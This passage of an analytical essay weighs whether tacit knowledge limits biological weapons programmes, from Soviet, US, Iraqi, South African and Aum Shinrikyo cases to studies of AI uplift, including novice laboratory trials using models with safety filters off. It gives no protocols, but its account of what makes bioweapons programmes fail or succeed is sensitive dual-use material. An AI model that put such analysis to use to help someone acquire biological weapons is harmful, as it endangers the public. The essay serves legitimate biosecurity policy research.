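| South Africa | 12 years, over $30 million | Little outside interference, but a director who diverted resources for personal gain | Poisons for assassinations |
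| Aum Shinrikyo | 6 years, about $10 million | Novices who feared punishment and had to hide from the police | Failure at every stage |

The most useful comparison is between the Soviet and American programmes. In her reply to the reviewers, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that by the 1960s the Soviet programme had achieved about as much as the American one, although it had started 20 years earlier. Money and time alone do not explain this, and neither does scientific freedom, since the Americans had far more of it and still disappointed their own military.

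The three smaller programmes are less informative because each lacked several things at once. Aum Shinrikyo had little relevant expertise, little time and leaders who punished bad news. It also lost know-how when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security. But the anthrax it sprayed was a harmless strain, so it failed partly because it lacked a dangerous one, the kind of material traditional controls are meant to guard.

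Alexander Montgomery wanted a table comparing every programme on every factor in the framework, to see which factors were necessary for success. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that the factors interact in such complex ways that a table might oversimplify them. She may be right, but that complexity makes her theory hard to test. With five cases and at least seven interacting factors, she can explain almost any outcome after the fact, but an analyst would struggle to predict one.

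Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who has studied why nuclear programmes fail, asked how the Soviet programme had achieved anything if its management was, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes it, the opposite of what efficient use of knowledge requires. He suggested that the programme was large and disorderly enough for scientists to hide from Moscow, whereas Iraqi scientists could not hide from Saddam Hussein.

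Ben Ouagrham-Gormley rejected the idea that scientists succeed if politicians leave them alone. The Soviet programme made progress even though the secret police, the Communist Party and the official trade unions were present in every facility. South Africa's programme is a good counterexample, because it was completely free of political and military control and still failed. But she also credited Soviet progress to certain facility directors and political figures who managed to rise above the system, and that sounds much like the room for manoeuvre Hymans had in mind.

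### Secrecy and the case for inspections

She thinks secrecy is the factor analysts most underrate. They usually treat it as an advantage to the weapons maker because a hidden programme is hard to find, but she argues that it also stops people learning. Managers who fear discovery divide the work so that nobody knows too much. Someone who gets stuck may then not know that a colleague elsewhere has the answer, or even that the colleague exists. Soviet authorities deliberately avoided links between facilities, so a discovery at one rarely reached the others.

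Secrecy also affects who gets jobs, because managers choose people they trust. A dentist loyal to the head of the South African programme once ran one of its facilities. People in such posts may use secrecy to hide their failures. In the Soviet, Iraqi and Aum programmes, where failure brought punishment, staff sometimes faked results.

For this reason Ben Ouagrham-Gormley values the BWC more than many analysts do, even though it has no verification system. By banning the weapons, it pushed every remaining programme underground, where conditions for learning are worse. She wants its members to add on-site inspections, though she does not expect inspectors to catch violators in the act. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative* she argues that the prospect of a visit can make a programme stop work, move equipment and destroy documents or stocks, citing Iraq, the Soviet Union and Aum Shinrikyo.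 If staff have not written down their latest changes, they may be unable to resume where they left off. She makes a similar case for export controls, which force a secret programme to buy from scattered suppliers whose goods may not work together.

In her reply to the roundtable, she calls the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons the best model because chemicals, like germs, have many civilian uses, so its inspectors visit sites regularly. She wants inspectors to pay as much attention to civilian and biodefence laboratories as to former weapons plants.

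The Soviet record limits what one can expect from a treaty and inspections. The Soviet programme expanded greatly after the country signed the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), and Lynn Eden, introducing the roundtable, cites a report that it produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria. Secrecy made the work slower and more expensive but did not stop a rich, determined state. The American programme, which ended in 1969, was also disappointing even though it broke no such treaty, so illegality cannot be the main reason these programmes underperform. Inspections of known laboratories would also do little about a small group working in a rented building, which the police would have to deal with.

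Montgomery mischievously suggested that if these weapons are so hard to make, perhaps governments should let their enemies waste money trying, especially as the attempt would reveal their intentions. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answered that the weapons are banned, that American intelligence has a poor record of judging such programmes, and that "what is unachievable in one context may be achievable in another". The United States and the Soviet Union did produce them. Her answer follows from her theory, because if people learn through years of stable work together, leaving them undisturbed gives them what they most need.

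### What counts as a weapon?

Hymans's main complaint was that the book doesn't clearly define success for a weapons programme. Without a definition, he argued, nobody can tell how far the barriers would protect anyone. He also thought the case studies had the worrying implication that killing a great many people might be easier than building a weapon for an army. An army wants a weapon that it can aim, that has predictable effects and that spares its own troops, but someone who only wants to kill many people can do without these qualities.

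Hymans's example was an accident in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, where between 66 and 300 people died of anthrax in April and May 1979, according to Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*. The authorities seized doctors' records and blamed contaminated meat. Russian and American scientists later established that the wind had spread the spores and traced them to their source, The Moscow Times reported in *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*. Hymans wrote that the leak might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had blown towards the town. Yet the book dates large-scale tests of the Soviet anthrax weapon to the late 1980s. He did not find it reassuring that a programme could come so close to catastrophe years before it had what its makers considered a proper weapon.

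Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that the book does define an effective working weapon, though she conceded that she should not have left the definition in a footnote. Such a weapon is one that "when delivered can produce mass casualty effects, not simply highly localized contamination". It requires a lethal agent that has survived development, testing and production, and a means of spreading the agent without destroying it. By this standard the United States and the Soviet Union succeeded, regardless of what their armed forces thought of the results, and Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo did not. She added that the Sverdlovsk accident involved an unfinished product, and that the Soviets did not complete the process for producing that anthrax until the early 1980s, at Stepnogorsk.

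The definition answers the complaint that she had not said what success means. It also changes how to read the book's argument, because two of the five programmes now count as successes, and the evidence shows that their work was slow, costly and disappointing.

It doesn't answer the point about Sverdlovsk, where people were killed by something that, on her account, was not yet a weapon. The later years at Stepnogorsk therefore show how long the Soviet Union took to get a product it was satisfied with, but the danger to the public had begun earlier. The accident shows that an agent can kill many people before anyone has finished turning it into a weapon. It gives no reason to think that beginners could make such an agent, because the anthrax that leaked came from a large state programme with decades of experience.

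Her definition also excludes smaller attacks. She left out the Rajneeshee cult, which Philip Egert had suggested as a sixth case, because it used a crude method meant for localised contamination. This is consistent with her definition, but it means an attack that made hundreds of people ill does not count against her thesis. Hymans makes a similar point in a footnote about South Africa's programme, which failed by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's standard but succeeded at its main task. It supplied poisons for assassination, and death squads linked to the apartheid government used them extensively.

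Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's cases provide the least evidence about terrorists. Her only example is Aum Shinrikyo, and she acknowledges that its money and stable surroundings made it more like a state than most terrorist groups are. Egert doubted that terrorist groups would often pursue bioweapons, since conventional attacks are cheaper and more certain. She replied that further research might prove him right, or might show that these groups are more sensitive than states to some of the factors in her framework.

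### A poor test of genetic engineering

From the 1970s the Soviet programme concentrated on genetically engineered agents, but after two decades of heavy spending it had produced no weapon based on them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley uses this as evidence against the fear that new biology leads quickly to new weapons. Montgomery found the failure "somewhat of a relief", but he did not think it was a good test of what genetic engineering could do, because the programme had so many other problems that he wondered how it had ever produced anything useful.

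Western analysts overestimated Soviet genetic engineering at the time. Some speculated that the Sverdlovsk anthrax was an engineered strain, and according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, it took 37 years to disprove this. Their mistake supports her complaint that analysts assume a new technique will soon become a weapon, but it does not support her argument against Montgomery.

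In her reply, she blames the failure of the programme's last 20 years on political interference, fragmentation, secrecy, poor coordination and the Soviet economy. These explanations are plausible, but in giving them she concedes most of Montgomery's point. The more of the failure she attributes to Soviet organisation, the less we can learn from the case about how hard the science is, or about what a well-run laboratory could do with today's far better tools.

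## Do new technologies, including AI, reduce the need for tacit knowledge?

Soviet weapons scientists worked before the internet and modern gene editing, so we cannot tell from their failures how much skill the same work would take today. James Revill discussed this question at a Geneva workshop in December 2012. The BWC secretariat had suggested that the web was helping people pass on tacit knowledge through online learning communities, and that kits let less skilled people do work that once required long training. Revill (2012) partly agreed in *Tacit knowledge and biological weapons regime*, where he accepted that information and communications technology could erode some aspects of tacit knowledge.

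Revill and Jefferson (2014), in *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime*, made the same case at greater length. They adapted Harry Collins's categories and divided tacit knowledge into three kinds: weak, which somebody could write down but has not; somatic, which is a bodily skill; and communal. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014) quote these categories in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*.

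By these definitions, technology most easily erodes weak tacit knowledge, such as the Moscow physicists' trick with the grease. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks people have to meet face to face to make such knowledge explicit, while Revill and Jefferson accept that technology can help make some of it explicit at a distance. They differ in degree, since Revill and Jefferson also conclude that analysts who neglect tacit knowledge get a distorted picture of the threat. Online video is harder to place in either account, because a viewer can copy a hand movement that nobody has put into words.

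### Deskilling as a promise and a threat

In the early 2000s, synthetic biologists set out to make biology easier to engineer, and some promised that almost anyone would be able to do it. In 2009 the political scientists Gautam Mukunda and Kenneth Oye called the field "a sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". They thought this would weaken one of the main barriers to biological weapons.

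Jefferson and colleagues compared the promise with studies of student teams in iGEM, an annual competition to build biological systems from standard parts. Although the teams had a lot of help from senior scientists, one student gave up laboratory work after a few weeks because there was no time to learn the basics. An ethnographer who followed two teams in 2009 also found that many of the standard parts did not work reliably. These observations show that the promise was premature, but they are now more than a decade old.

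Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014), in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, asked why people kept making the promise anyway. In February 2014 they held a workshop in London for 23 scientists, policy experts, journalists and social scientists, where Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley spoke about the barriers to making bioweapons. One synthetic biologist replied that every laboratory has poor communication and unreliable protocols, and that an engineering approach would remove many of these problems. The biosecurity specialists then worried that attackers would benefit too.

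Other synthetic biologists then offered a milder account of deskilling. One said that aircraft manufacturers assemble well-understood parts systematically, but few ordinary people could build an airliner and fly it. On this account, deskilling makes a process more systematic, but the work still requires a team and costly facilities.

Marris and colleagues conclude that institutions reinterpret "tacit knowledge" and "deskilling" to suit their aims, often without noticing. When synthetic biologists want to show how revolutionary their field is, they stress that craft skill will disappear, but when the field starts to look dangerous, they stress that skill still matters. Biosecurity organisations have a reason to overlook tacit knowledge, because it makes the threat they exist to manage look smaller. The BWC secretariat, which had written about the web spreading tacit knowledge, later described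 a growing need for such knowledge as a new trend, though sociologists regard tacit knowledge as an ordinary part of all science.

This reading of the workshop is plausible, but different people gave the two accounts of deskilling. Marris and colleagues also acknowledge that the British scientists present were partly disagreeing with American scientists who weren't there. Scholars of tacit knowledge, too, have an interest in its being seen as important, and people's motives for making a claim don't determine whether it is true.

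Marris also had a more testable disagreement, with Drew Endy, an American founder of the field. Endy asked on Twitter what fraction of iGEM teams could reconstruct a disease-causing virus if the rules changed. Marris answered that none could, because the students were unlikely to have the tacit knowledge. Endy called that wishful thinking.

### The CRISPR study

Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2018), in *Anticipating emerging biotechnology threats*, examined whether a newer technology, the gene-editing tool CRISPR, reduces the need for skill. Scientists and officials had described CRISPR as cheap, quick and easy to use. In the research literature, they found that CRISPR often cut DNA in places the user had not intended. The software for predicting these errors missed many of them, and different programs produced different results. Remedies that worked in one kind of cell often failed in another,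 so users needed expertise to choose among them.

They also cite a study by Thompson and Zyontz, who found that many researchers ordered CRISPR materials but few published results. Researchers close to the pioneering centres in California and Massachusetts did better, which Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley take as a sign of tacit knowledge. It may be, but these researchers may also have had more money or better colleagues.

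Another of their cases is harder to interpret. In 2016 a Chinese team led by Chunyu Han reported a rival gene-editing tool called NgAgo. Only 9 of 105 researchers who answered an online survey could get it to work. Han replied that the method required "superb experimental skills", but his laboratory did not let visitors try the key experiments, and in 2017 the team retracted its paper. Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley suggest that the two sides might have found the cause only by working together at the bench. But when others can't repeat a result, the original team may have had a skill the others lacked, or it may have been wrong. Collins did not face this problem with his laser, because several laboratories had one that worked.

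Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley concluded that CRISPR was harder to use than its reputation suggested, and that editing a pathogen would be a small part of making a weapon. They could not tell whether gene editing was removing the need for tacit knowledge or creating a need for new kinds, because nobody had compared how hard different CRISPR experiments were to repeat. They called for detailed case studies of laboratories to find out. CRISPR had been used as an editing tool for only about six years, and some of the problems they described were those of a young technique. Regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment in 2023, so specialist companies have since learned to control the errors well enough for medicine.

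### Can a beginner use an AI's advice?

An AI model can answer questions and suggest what to try after an experiment fails, which no kit or protocol could do. This is part of what an experienced colleague does, so AI challenges the tacit-knowledge argument more directly than CRISPR did.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley responds in an undated article in the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She argues that a novice cannot judge whether an AI's advice is right, and that AI-generated protocols can contain critical errors that only an expert would notice. Even instructions without errors are only explicit knowledge, and do not give the reader laboratory skills or the ability to adapt a procedure to local water, equipment and materials. Experts can make better use of the advice, but they still have to test it in the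 laboratory.

She also objects that most assessments stop at the design of an agent. Each later stage in turning that design into a weapon needs different skills and is another point at which the agent can fail. She accuses analysts of defining tacit knowledge too narrowly, as a set of tips that better tools can put into words. That definition leaves out unconscious personal skill, communal knowledge and the habits of an organisation.

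Her point about novices is weaker where an experiment gives quick, clear feedback. A novice who cannot judge advice beforehand can follow it, see that the result is wrong and ask again. People acquire much tacit knowledge this way, and a patient adviser might speed it up. Her point is stronger for the later stages of weapons work, where, as she told her reviewers, there are no clear milestones, so a novice might not find out that the advice was wrong.

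Her argument about instructions also does not apply in the same way to automation. If a machine handles the samples, the user needs less manual skill, although someone still has to choose the task and recognise a bad result. Vogel's *AI and bio threat assessments*, an undated article from July 2025 or later, mentions automated laboratories that people could use remotely as a possible future concern. She writes that AI could matter for bioweapons development but that the possibility "remains distant". She is more interested in how analysts might use AI to look for suspicious activity, and she warns that AI works only with codified information and so cannot assess the tacit knowledge in a weapons programme.

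### The case that words are enough

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, reject the tacit-knowledge barrier altogether. They argue that AI developers' safety assessments have relied on this barrier and so created a false sense of security. They see tacit knowledge as a collection of separate capabilities, and argue that success in a technical project can be broken down into elements, on each of which an AI model can give guidance in words. A University of Virginia blog post, *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), summarises their position as a proposal to stop presuming that biological weapons require tacit knowledge.

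Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is Anders Breivik, a Norwegian ultranationalist with no scientific training who taught himself complex chemical syntheses from online sources and built a bomb. He worked alone and had to solve unexpected problems along the way. Brent and McKelvey consider his work more complex than the laboratory handling of animal viruses.

One could discount Breivik's case because he was doing chemistry, and chemicals are more predictable than living organisms, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says of uranium. A study of Aum Shinrikyo also suggested that biological weapons require more tacit knowledge than chemical ones. But Marris and colleagues criticised that suggestion, because Polanyi held that all scientific work depends on tacit knowledge. If they are right, the fact that Breivik was doing chemistry is not enough to dismiss his case.

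A better reply is that Breivik acquired the tacit knowledge he needed through months of practice. On this view, tacit knowledge still matters, but the need for it is less reassuring because he learned it without a teacher. His case shows only that one person succeeded, not how many others tried and failed. He also worked without the communal knowledge that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks a biological weapon requires.

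Brent and McKelvey base their claims about AI on dialogues with three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). They judged the guidance accurate and concluded that models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. Experts can use such dialogues to check whether advice is correct, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disputes whether a beginner could carry it out, and testing that requires observing beginners as they try.

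### Can a written test measure tacit knowledge?

Götting and colleagues tried to measure practical skill with written questions in their *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025). Dozens of virologists with doctorates helped write 322 questions about laboratory problems, many with images. The questions were meant to cover tacit and visual knowledge as well as textbook facts. Expert virologists who could use the internet averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8%, better than 94% of the experts.

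Once somebody can write a question and mark the answer, the knowledge it tests is explicit. The test therefore measures what Revill and Jefferson call weak tacit knowledge, the things experts know but seldom publish. The result is important because it suggests that AI models have absorbed a lot of know-how that newcomers once had to get from a colleague. It can't show whether anyone has the manual skill to do the work. The experts' scores support this, since virologists who got most of the questions wrong still run experiments for a living.

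A later study widened the gap between AI's measured benefit on written tests and in laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices written biology tests with and without AI models. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score for comparison. The models alone did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not adding much.

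### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest laboratory test, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of practical experience in the main techniques. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped Massachusetts laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models had their safety filters off and included o3, which had outscored the virologists.

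The participants worked alone on tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. The staff gave them goals but no protocols or technical training. The main measure was whether a person completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

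AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended almost every session, the difference was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the AI group. After the trial, they pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no benefit and a substantial one.

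So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing them, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. We can conclude that these models did not turn most novices into competent virologists in eight weeks, but not that they made no difference.

Some of the results support Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. The models often gave wrong answers about which DNA and materials to use. The AI group placed its first orders sooner but was no more likely to get them right, and people who used the models more did no better in cell culture. The AI group's confidence in the models fell during the trial, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

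The cell culture result fits poorly with her argument and Vogel's. Hong and colleagues had expected the task to be hard because people usually learn sterile technique and how to judge the health of cells from a mentor. More than half of the internet group did it without a mentor or AI. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model. This is good evidence for Revill and Jefferson's view that communications technology can erode tacit knowledge, and it suggests that this includes some bodily skills.

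The trial also bears indirectly on the argument between Marris and Endy. Nine of the 153 novices completed the core tasks, but all the novices had an equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials. They also did the tasks separately rather than carrying one project through from start to finish. Because they worked alone, the trial could not measure communal knowledge. It also stopped well before anything resembling weaponisation.

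### Experts and newer models

Experienced biologists may gain more from AI than novices, since they can recognise bad advice and already have the manual skills. The evidence about them comes from written work, and there seems to be no published trial that compares their lab work with and without AI. Anthropic reported in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview that biologists with doctorates wrote better plans for a catastrophic biological scenario with AI than with the internet alone, with average scores of 0.64 and 0.37. The assessors considered none of the plans fully viable.

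The models have also changed since the summer of 2025. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 arrived only in the last weeks of the novice trial, and developers have released several generations since. Hong and colleagues warned against using their results as an estimate of worst-case risk. No one appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of late-2026 models.

AI developers have had to decide which precautions their models need without proof that a novice could build a weapon with a model's help. In "System Card: Claude Opus 5.5" (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower of its two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns non-novel weapons. A company can reasonably make that judgement without such proof, because it concerns precautions. In "Fable and Mythos 5.2" (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic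 had judged a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, not to have crossed the higher threshold, for novel weapons. He agreed, but doubted that the tests behind such judgements would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.
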